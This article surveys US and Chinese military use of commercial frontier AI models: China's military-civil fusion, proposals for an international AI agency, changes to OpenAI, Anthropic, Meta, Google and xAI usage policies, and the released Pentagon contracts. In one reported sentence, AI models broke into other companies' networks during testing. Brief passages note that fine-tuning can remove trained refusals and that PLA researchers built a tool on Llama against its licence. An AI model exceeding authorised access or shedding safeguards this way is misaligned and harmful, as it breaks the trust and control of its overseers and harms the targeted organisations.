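# Military use of commercial frontier AI models in the United States and China

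## Frontier models, armed forces and the idea of a civilian-only agency

The armed forces of the United States and China use artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies built for the general market. The same model, or a closely related one, may help a student with an essay and a military staff with sorting intelligence reports. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons and the internet, and private industry followed, but industry has so far led the development of AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while US firms invested about $47 billion.

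The main American buyer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The Chinese buyer is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Both now share models, staff, computing and contracts with civilian developers, a relationship described here as "entanglement". Outsiders learn about it from contract papers, court records, procurement notices, research papers and legal texts, which are evidence of different things. An award notice, for instance, shows that a military agreed to buy something, but not that any unit used it.

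The entanglement of commercial and military AI matters beyond defence purchasing because some proposals for an international AI agency would give the agency authority over civilian AI but not military AI.

### What a frontier model is and who holds it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write computer code, translate a document or summarise a report, although nobody built it for any of those jobs in particular. Models lose the frontier label quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observed that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Trager and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier AI only if it is also capable enough to pose risks to public safety. The first definition is enough for tracking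 who buys which models, though a regulator would probably need the public-safety condition.

Training a model produces a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, which produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Nearly everything the model has learned is in the weights, so whoever has them can run the model and alter it. As Trager and colleagues point out, the weights are digital files that can be copied exactly and carried away on consumer-grade storage, and running a model takes much less computing than creating it. Many more organisations can therefore use a frontier model than could train one.

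The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. An army might fine-tune a model on its own manuals and old exercise reports. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama models and many of those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The developer cannot recall the weights once it has published them. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and supplies access or hosted copies. Most customers send their requests to computers under the developer's control, and the developer can refuse a request, close an account or replace the model. It can see less of how a copy is used when that copy runs on a government's classified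 network.

### Four ways for an armed force to get a model

The most direct way for armed forces to gain access to a frontier model is to contract with its developer. The developer's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model, then becomes negotiable, and a government has unusual bargaining power as a customer.

An armed force can also buy access to a model through a contractor. Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, builds other companies' models into its products. The military user deals with Palantir, and the developer's terms apply to that user only through Palantir's contract. The developer may know little about how its model is used day to day.

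Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model without a contract. The licence may forbid military use, but a developer can hardly enforce it without knowing who downloaded the weights. An open-weight model is the obvious choice for an army that expects to fight the developer's own country, because nobody can cut off its access.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without access to its weights, also makes even a closed model partly available to people its developer would never accept as customers. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that developers might struggle to protect widely deployed models from imitation.

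Theft would be a fifth way. Trager and colleagues judged that determined states were already capable of it, but a successful theft leaves little public record.

### Military-civil fusion

The Chinese military buys civilian AI under a state policy called military-civil fusion, or civil-military fusion, which aims to join civilian and military research, industry and procurement. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the idea to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made the policy a pillar of his defence agenda. Deng mainly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi wants the two sectors to work as one system, in which the military can draw on civilian technology and civilian firms compete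 for its orders. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a US commission on relations with China, described the policy as a consequential part of Beijing's effort to catch up with and then surpass the United States. Beijing has used the term less often in public in recent years, though McFaul and colleagues see no change in its goals.

The Communist Party's top leaders direct China's policy of military-civil fusion. Xinhua, the official news agency, reported in *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017) that a new commission under Xi would decide and coordinate the major questions and answer to the party's Political Bureau. The State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, also take part. *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion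 Development*, a government plan for science and technology, cites directions from both bodies and from the party's Central Committee.

Under the policy, the state mostly invites private firms to take part in defence work. In a December 2017 circular, China's State Council (2017) allowed private investors to hold shares in defence companies, except in special fields such as strategic weapons, and promised to require fewer permits for weapons production. An official text, China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2021), calls for lower "access thresholds" and for policies that bring more capable enterprises, talent and capital into defence work.

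Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said in January 2020 that Chinese law forces companies to share their technology with the military. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looked for such a law and did not find one. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) describes broad duties to assist national security in several statutes, and acknowledges that the party-state could take a technology from a particular firm without any law. But its analysts thought military-civil fusion relied more on incentives than on coercion, and that coercion was a poor way to obtain complex systems from thousands of suppliers. Firms also stall. When a regulator demanded user data from Didi, the ride-hailing company first hesitated and then handed over the data as paper printouts.

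Analysts disagree about how well military-civil fusion works. CNAS was sceptical in 2021. Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech enterprises did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. State-owned arms makers still dominated the sector, and China barred companies with foreign investors from the necessary licences, which kept out many of its leading technology firms. Investment funds for fusion announced more than $68.5 billion, but some apparently never spent all they had raised. Lee (2025) argued in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, a US Marine Corps University Press article, that the strategy had accelerated the PLA's modernisation.

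The best public data come from McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions did. One of them, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, which companies outside state ownership had rarely done before. Yet eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

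These findings are compatible because the two figures have different denominators. A small share of China's private technology firms can still make up a large share of the PLA's AI suppliers. The procurement notices exclude classified purchases, the ownership data rely on what companies disclosed, and "AI-related" covers drones and virtual-reality trainers as well as language models. The contracts with a listed price totaled $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that fusion caused the pattern. It seems fair to conclude that many private firms now sell AI to the PLA, but that this falls well short of making every Chinese AI company an arm of the military.

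The ambition is not unique to China. CNAS noted that Chinese strategists also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and consider the United States the country that has achieved the most fusion.

### Proposals for an international agency

Most proposals for an international AI agency draw at least loosely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit military use. Its inspectors check that states are not secretly building weapons, but the agency cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett et al., *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

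Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, gave an early and influential account of what an AI equivalent might do. They sketched four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific consensus, a collaborative to spread access to advanced AI, a joint project for safety research, and an "Advanced AI Governance Organization". The last would set international safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. At its lightest, monitoring could rely on self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger version would audit national regulators, as the UN's aviation agency does. The most intrusive would detect and inspect large data centres, which is closest to the IAEA's work. They saw agreements on states' own AI development, such as arms control treaties, as a more distant prospect.

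*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would introduce inspections late and limit them to the largest computing clusters. The precedent is the IAEA, whose members agreed on a model text for inspections only thirteen years after it was founded.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that most discussions of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Software spreads and changes in ways that uranium does not, private companies lead AI development, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. One of the more hopeful works argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors focused on computer chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Others note that once someone has released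 a trained model's weights, it is too late to control the chips that trained it. Hatz thinks the analogy remains useful even where it fails, because it helps to know which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

The agency is still only a proposal. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no interest among governments in anything as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in late 2024, does not mention an agency.

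### Why stop at civilian AI

A civilian-only mandate covers civilian AI but not military or national-security AI. Trager and colleagues, who proposed an international body to certify national regulators, gave three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, they expected the serious risks to appear there first, because private firms do most of the work at the frontier. Second, international rules for industry have working precedents in aviation and shipping, and governments were already discussing rules for AI. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want its difficulties to delay everything else. They also called regulating military AI urgent, and hoped that methods of monitoring companies could later be used to monitor armies.

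The third reason is secrecy. States keep their military capabilities secret, and Ho and colleagues expected some to refuse an agreement for fear that inspectors would pass secrets to an adversary or that the adversary would cheat. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds a similar separation in domestic rules, with exemptions for defence or national security across the AI rules it covers.

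Past arms control only partly supports this argument. Under the first START treaty, which cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons, each side let the other's inspectors stay around the clock at certain facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors into its member states and oversees the destruction of their stockpiles. But governments can withdraw their consent. Wasil and colleagues record that Russia halted inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military AI production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, and names political will and loss of privacy as the likely obstacles. The case for excluding armed forces therefore rests more on what governments will accept than on what inspectors could do. It may still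 be stronger for AI than for missiles, because an inspector with full access to a model could copy it, while one who counts missiles learns little about how to build them.

Verification could also expose companies' secrets. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. A civilian-only agency would therefore still face disputes over secrets.

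A civilian-only agency would also have to define which AI is military. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Elsewhere they write that the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is used. A nuclear warhead or a purpose-built targeting system is military by either test. A commercial model that an army has licensed or downloaded is civilian by the first test, because a company built it, but military by the second, because soldiers use it. Trager and colleagues saw some advantage in this overlap, because much military technology is based on civilian technology, so rules for civilian technology could also make military technology safer. But an army that relies on a commercial model also has reason to keep inspectors away from it. It is unclear whether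 an agency's authority can stop at civilian AI when civilians and soldiers use the same model.

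## How US developers changed their rules on military use, 2024 to 2025

At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI and Meta both prohibited military use of their models, and Google had publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025, OpenAI had deleted its ban, Meta had exempted American agencies and their contractors from its ban, and Google had withdrawn its pledge. Anthropic negotiated exceptions for selected government agencies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no general military ban in the terms it published in January 2025.

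Most of these rules are usage policies, which developers make binding by including them in their terms of service or a model's licence. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different restrictions. Few concerned military work. Seven policies explicitly prohibited weapons content and seven prohibited surveillance, while 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation. The weapons figure may be a little low, because Klyman counted a restriction only where its wording closely matched the category. Developers alone decide what their policies contain and rarely disclose how they enforce them.

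Developers often consider their usage policies when they filter training data and train models to refuse requests. Removing a restriction from a policy does not undo that training, so a model may still refuse requests that its developer now allows.

### OpenAI: a ban deleted, then a requirement for approval

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. The rewritten policy prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) first reported the removal.

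The new wording banned harmful acts rather than a whole field of activity. An army that used ChatGPT to draft purchase orders might have broken the old rule but would not have broken the new one. The text on weapons became slightly stricter, since it now covered using them as well as developing them.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date, but describes the revision only as making the policies "clearer" and adding guidance for particular services. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because ordinary users around the world could now build their own versions of ChatGPT.

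Within days, OpenAI gave a second explanation. It told reporters that some national-security work fitted its mission, and that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. According to the statement in Naval Technology, it had been unclear whether the old rule on "military" use allowed such projects. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke about the work at Davos on 16 January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that the company had also held early talks with the government about preventing veteran suicide. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Makanju described the old rule as "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people had thought it ruled out uses that OpenAI considered beneficial. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that OpenAI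 had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could proceed.

The claim about clarity has some merit. The old policy listed military use as an example of physically dangerous activity, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether it covered harmless military work. But OpenAI could have settled the question by keeping the ban and listing exceptions. It seems more likely that the company wanted to be able to work with the Pentagon and that the ambiguity was one obstacle.

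Critics objected to what OpenAI had removed and to the vagueness of what replaced it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, thought it notable that OpenAI removed the words while armed forces were using AI to target civilians in Gaza. Myers West also asked how OpenAI would enforce such vague language. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Khlaaf also expected language models' errors and biases to make military operations less precise and to harm civilians. Models have become far more accurate since then, which weakens that prediction, but Khlaaf's point about legality does not depend on how accurate models are.

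Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, questioned whether "weapons" was a usable boundary, since a weapon works as part of a larger system that includes its command and control. She thought it would be disingenuous for a company to help run that system while claiming to have no part in weapons.

OpenAI's Felix replied that nobody, including a military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property, but declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. At Davos, Makanju said OpenAI would keep its ban on developing weapons, Semafor reported. Neither statement dealt with Suchman's case of software that supports an operation without being part of a weapon, or explained how OpenAI would enforce the rules. In 2023, the company had refused to say whether it would hold the Pentagon to even the old ban.

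The company continued to seek defence business during 2024. By October, Fortune (2024) described OpenAI as veering into military contracting.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October, again contained an explicit rule about national-security customers. The policy prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". It also prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use", and specified that this included conventional weapons. Customers could not automate high-stakes national-security decisions without human review, or monitor or profile people's private information without their authorisation.

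OpenAI dropped its general military ban and later required customers to get its approval for work in that field. Read literally, the 2025 text allowed OpenAI to approve intelligence analysis but not weapons work. The version in force since November 2026 is more flexible because it lets OpenAI grant chosen partners exceptions to certain restrictions case by case.

### Anthropic: exceptions for selected agencies

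Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June 2024, prohibited particular activities, several of them ordinary work for an army, rather than military use as a whole. Customers could not use Claude to produce, modify or design weapons or other systems intended to injure or kill people, to break into computer systems, or to identify material for a government to censor. The policy also prohibited tracking people without their consent, and listed "battlefield management applications" there, alongside facial recognition and predictive policing.

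The same document allowed Anthropic to agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers". Anthropic could fit the terms to the customer's public mission and legal powers if it judged the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. A government agency could therefore get permission that a private company could not.

Anthropic explained in June 2024 that it was using this power to let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. The company's examples were combating human trafficking, uncovering covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity so that diplomats had time to prevent it. Restrictions on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. The exceptions initially covered only models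 at "AI Safety Level 2" on the company's own scale of capabilities and required safeguards.

Anthropic made exceptions to part of its general policy for selected customers, but kept the ban on weapons work even for them. It said the change would adapt its terms to governments' needs and legal authority, and promote peace and security. The exceptions were narrow on paper, but in practice it could be hard to tell which uses they covered, because an analyst who uses Claude to warn of an attack may study the same troop movements as one who is choosing targets.

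Anthropic, too, moved in late 2024 to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through government contractors, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also developed a version called Claude Gov for the intelligence agencies.

The limits on surveillance caused friction in 2025. Gizmodo reported that agencies were using Claude for national-security work such as cybersecurity. It also reported that Anthropic's policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance and had fewer exceptions than competitors' policies. The article contrasted this with an OpenAI rule against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might permit legally authorised monitoring. OpenAI's October 2025 wording appears stricter because it requires authorisation from the people concerned.

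Anthropic revised its general policy again, effective 15 September 2025. The revision added a section prohibiting attacks on computers and networks, in response to models that could carry out long tasks on their own (Anthropic, 2025). For agencies with negotiated terms, the uses still forbidden at the end of the year depended on their contracts. Anthropic kept at least two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, and both led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

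### Meta: the ban stays, but not for Washington

Meta attached its rules to the licence for its open-weight Llama models. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited activities that risked death or bodily harm, listing "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" as the first examples. It also prohibited work subject to US arms export regulations.

In early November 2024, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and to companies that support them. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Oracle was building a tool on Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults sooner. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was fine-tuning Llama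 for work closer to combat, to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* pointed out that this use departed sharply from Meta's written policy. Meta kept the military ban in its terms for Llama 3 and repeated it in the Llama 4 licence in 2025, but granted the exemption through separate permission. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and others whose intended use is "currently prohibited" to write in, and promises to consider their requests case by case.

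At the end of 2025, the licence still forbade military use without Meta's permission. It is much less clear what remained off limits to the American agencies that had permission. Clegg's announcement did not ban weapons work. It made countries responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully, and referred to the principles in a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed.

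Clegg justified the change mainly by competition with China. He expected a global standard for open-source AI to emerge, as had happened with the Linux operating system, and wanted it to be American. China and other competitors were investing heavily in their own open models, and he thought democracies would be better off if American models prevailed. He also said military use would contribute to the security of the United States and its closest allies.

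Meta also had a commercial reason. On 1 November, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the PLA, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for a bill that could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, treated Meta's announcement as a defence of its open-weight releases as much as a move into military work.

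The Reuters report probably did not cause Meta's decision, although the timing is consistent with that. Several of the partners' projects were already under way when Clegg described them, and recruiting 14 partners takes more than a few days. The report may have affected the timing and framing of Meta's announcement.

The Chinese case also exposed a weakness in Clegg's argument. Distributing an American open-weight model widely may help make it the world's standard, but it also makes it available to the PLA. The Chinese researchers went ahead even though the licence forbade what they did.

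### Google: a pledge withdrawn

Google made a promise about its own conduct rather than a rule for customers. It stemmed from Project Maven, a Pentagon project for which Google developed AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

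Pichai responded in June 2018 with a set of principles that listed four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies built mainly to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

In the same document as the pledge, Google promised to continue working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The pledge's exclusions also left considerable room for interpretation. The weapons exclusion covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Software that sorts drone footage might fall outside that definition, even if commanders later use the results to choose targets. The version of Google's *AI Principles* in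 use in 2024 kept the four exclusions but added that the list might evolve.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the deletion by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. Google's *Responsible AI* set out the new principles, which had three broad themes: innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

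Google kept parts of its 2018 list as general commitments. It still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. It dropped the explicit exclusions for weapons and surveillance, so by the end of 2025 it could consider a weapons project on its merits. Separate terms still prohibited customers from using its services illegally.

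The revised principles also direct Google to consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". The 2018 version contained a similar test, but the test matters more now because armed forces want to buy the same models as everyone else, and Google could argue that it has built nothing specifically for war.

In their announcement, executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI and a more complex geopolitical landscape, but did not name China. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals.

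Google's announcement also did not mention the deleted promises. Fortune (2025) reported that when AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the same announcement. In a letter published by his office, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the closest the announcement came to acknowledging the change was a commitment to pursue AI responsibly, which he called vague. The criticism seems fair. The argument that democracies should lead in AI explains why Google would work with the Pentagon, which it had been free to do since 2018, but not why it needed to withdraw its promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

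### xAI: no military ban to remove

From 2 January 2025, xAI's (2025) policy allowed customers to use the company's service as they saw fit, as long as they used it to "be a good human", obeyed the law, did no harm and respected the company's safeguards. The policy did not mention armed forces or conventional weapons.

xAI's rules prohibited developing biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. They also barred customers from using the service to destroy property or "critically harm" human life, and listed espionage and spying as examples of illegal activity. Taken literally, these rules would exclude most uses of a weapon and much of what an intelligence agency does. But the ban on espionage appeared under the instruction to comply with the law, so an agency could argue that it covered only unlawful spying. The ban on harming people had no such qualification, and xAI did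 not explain how it would apply to a lawful military operation.

xAI's *Terms of Service* of June 2025 required business customers to follow the same policy. When xAI released the weights of its Grok 2 model that year, it also made commercial use conditional on following the policy. In August 2026 the company, under its new name, published the same central prohibitions on harm, again with no general ban on military use (SpaceXSI, 2026).

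### Whether the rules could bind an army

The strongest practical argument for relaxing the rules is that if one company refuses military work, another may do it instead. Fortune noted that Palantir took up Project Maven after Google's employees protested. If another supplier will always step in, a developer that stays away gives up its influence over how the military uses AI. This is a reason to take part, but it gives little guidance on which limits a developer should keep. OpenAI and Anthropic both sought defence work while keeping written bans on weapons.

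Those bans matter only if the developer can detect a violation and is willing to act on it. Anthropic's 2024 policy provided for its own staff to monitor use and allowed them to slow down, suspend or end a customer's access. Meta says it cannot see the inputs or outputs of downloaded copies of Llama. Clegg's announcement said IBM was bringing Llama to national-security agencies in data centres that the agencies managed themselves. Meta would depend on the agencies or their contractors to report misuse there.

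When a military buys a model through a contractor, the rules may be worded differently from the developer's published policy. Klyman found it unclear how far developers' custom contracts with cloud providers and other distributors alter the published policies. Suchman and Myers West had raised a related concern about OpenAI in 2024, because Microsoft, a major defence contractor, was reselling its software. A published usage policy therefore shows what a developer was willing to say in public, but it is weaker evidence of the terms a particular military customer had to follow.

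## What the Pentagon's contracts with four AI developers say

In September 2026, more than 400 pages of documents became public from the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and from later amendments. With help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept had obtained them by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to request federal records. Biddle (2026) reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the documents.

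### Four prototype agreements

OpenAI's agreement came first. The Pentagon listed it among its new contracts in June 2025, and an official said the next day that more deals for "frontier AI" were coming, DefenseScoop reported. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the department, announced awards of up to $200 million each to all four companies (CDAO 2025).

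All four contracts are "other transaction agreements" for prototypes. Congress created this type of agreement partly to attract companies that did not normally work for the military, and most federal procurement rules do not apply to it. The Pentagon and the company can negotiate many terms that a standard contract would largely fix in advance, such as who owns the resulting technology. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition.

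This flexibility appealed to Silicon Valley. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes distrust and disdain between the technology industry and the Pentagon, and says that by the early 2000s people on both sides thought the relationship urgently needed repair. But the agreements can make it harder to follow what happens after a trial. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 18 weapon systems that had used prototype agreements. It recommended that the Pentagon systematically track the standard production contracts that resulted from these agreements, and reported that the Pentagon agreed.

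The $200 million figure is a maximum, and the Pentagon may have committed far less. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, lists the potential value of OpenAI's award as $1,999,999, about 1 percent of that maximum. The entry originally listed $1,999,998, and the Pentagon has since extended the possible end date by a year, to June 2027.

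The HigherGov database lists $1,999,998 for Anthropic (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*) and the same amount for Google (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*). These smaller figures are probably what the Pentagon committed at the start, with the option of ordering more work later. Neither figure shows how much the Pentagon has paid.

HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015* names the recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, rather than xAI. The award is for the same amount in the same month, and its number directly follows those of the other three, so it is very likely the one the Pentagon announced for xAI.

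### What the companies agreed to do

Under the agreements, the companies would build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" throughout the armed forces. Biddle found possible applications in the papers including "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. This description is broad enough to cover both ordering spare parts and helping a commander decide what to attack.

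The Pentagon had been even less specific in public, and did not say which missions the companies' work would support, according to Albon (2025), *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. It said the companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for example searching several databases and then drafting a report. Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, expected commercial products to speed up the use of AI in warfighting, intelligence and office systems.

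Biddle reported that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. Some applications in the agreements may not have reached those networks.

The agreements also cover much more than software delivery. All four contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the Pentagon each give the other information, including data. This helps both sides because the Pentagon knows what its staff need and where a model fails them, while the developer knows how the model works and what the next one may be able to do.

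Anthropic described a similar exchange when it won its award. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reports that the company planned to build prototypes using Pentagon data, work with the department on how adversaries might use AI, and share technical findings. If a developer is allowed to use what it learns from such exchanges to improve its commercial models, military work could affect the product that civilians use, even if no military data reaches them.

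Some of the work requires the developers' own engineers. xAI offered "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside the customer and adapt the product to its needs, as well as staff with security clearances. This arrangement would involve much more contact between the developer's staff and the armed forces than selling a finished model. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists defence, healthcare and science among the areas xAI had in mind.

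The companies also had to advise the Pentagon about the dangers of future AI. The contracts scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the developers would predict what could go wrong with models they had not yet released. The stated reason was that frontier developers can clearly see what technology is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". The work also included tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical crisis.

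In a passage of Biddle's report that the AI Now Institute republished, Heidy Khlaaf, now the institute's chief scientist, said that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and argued for independent assessment. She also questioned whether the companies were fit to report on these risks, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing.

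Developers have a conflict of interest, since one that forecasts serious problems with its next model may lose a sale. The Pentagon should still ask for their forecasts, because nobody outside a company knows as much about its unreleased models. Under the quoted clause, the Pentagon asks for these forecasts but does not give developers the final decision on what is safe. Khlaaf's objection would be strongest if the Pentagon had no independent tests to check what the companies told it.

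Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, went further, telling Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers provide for close collaboration, which supports the first part of her claim. They also mention warfighting, but a general clause about military advantage does not establish that an engineer at any of the four companies built a targeting system.

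### What remains secret

The release mainly covered the original agreements and their amendments. The Pentagon has since made further deals to put commercial models on classified networks, but much less is known about those. Biddle had obtained one contract reflecting OpenAI's classified deployment and was still waiting for equivalent documents from the other companies.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a group of these deals. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) listed seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, counted eight that July in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), which also included Oracle. She complained that the department had released virtually no details of the terms or meaningful information about safeguards against misuse.

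According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official said that some of the companies had active contracts when the Pentagon announced the deals, while others had reached agreements and would sign formal contracts later. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it was paying each company.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's agreement. The Pentagon had redacted most of the surrounding text. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with that number that day.

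OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft. He said OpenAI rejected the wording, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and the signed contract does not contain it.

The circumstances of the release make this explanation harder to accept. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts and asked the Pentagon to exclude drafts. None of the papers it received is marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked about this document, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that it was the signed and executed version.

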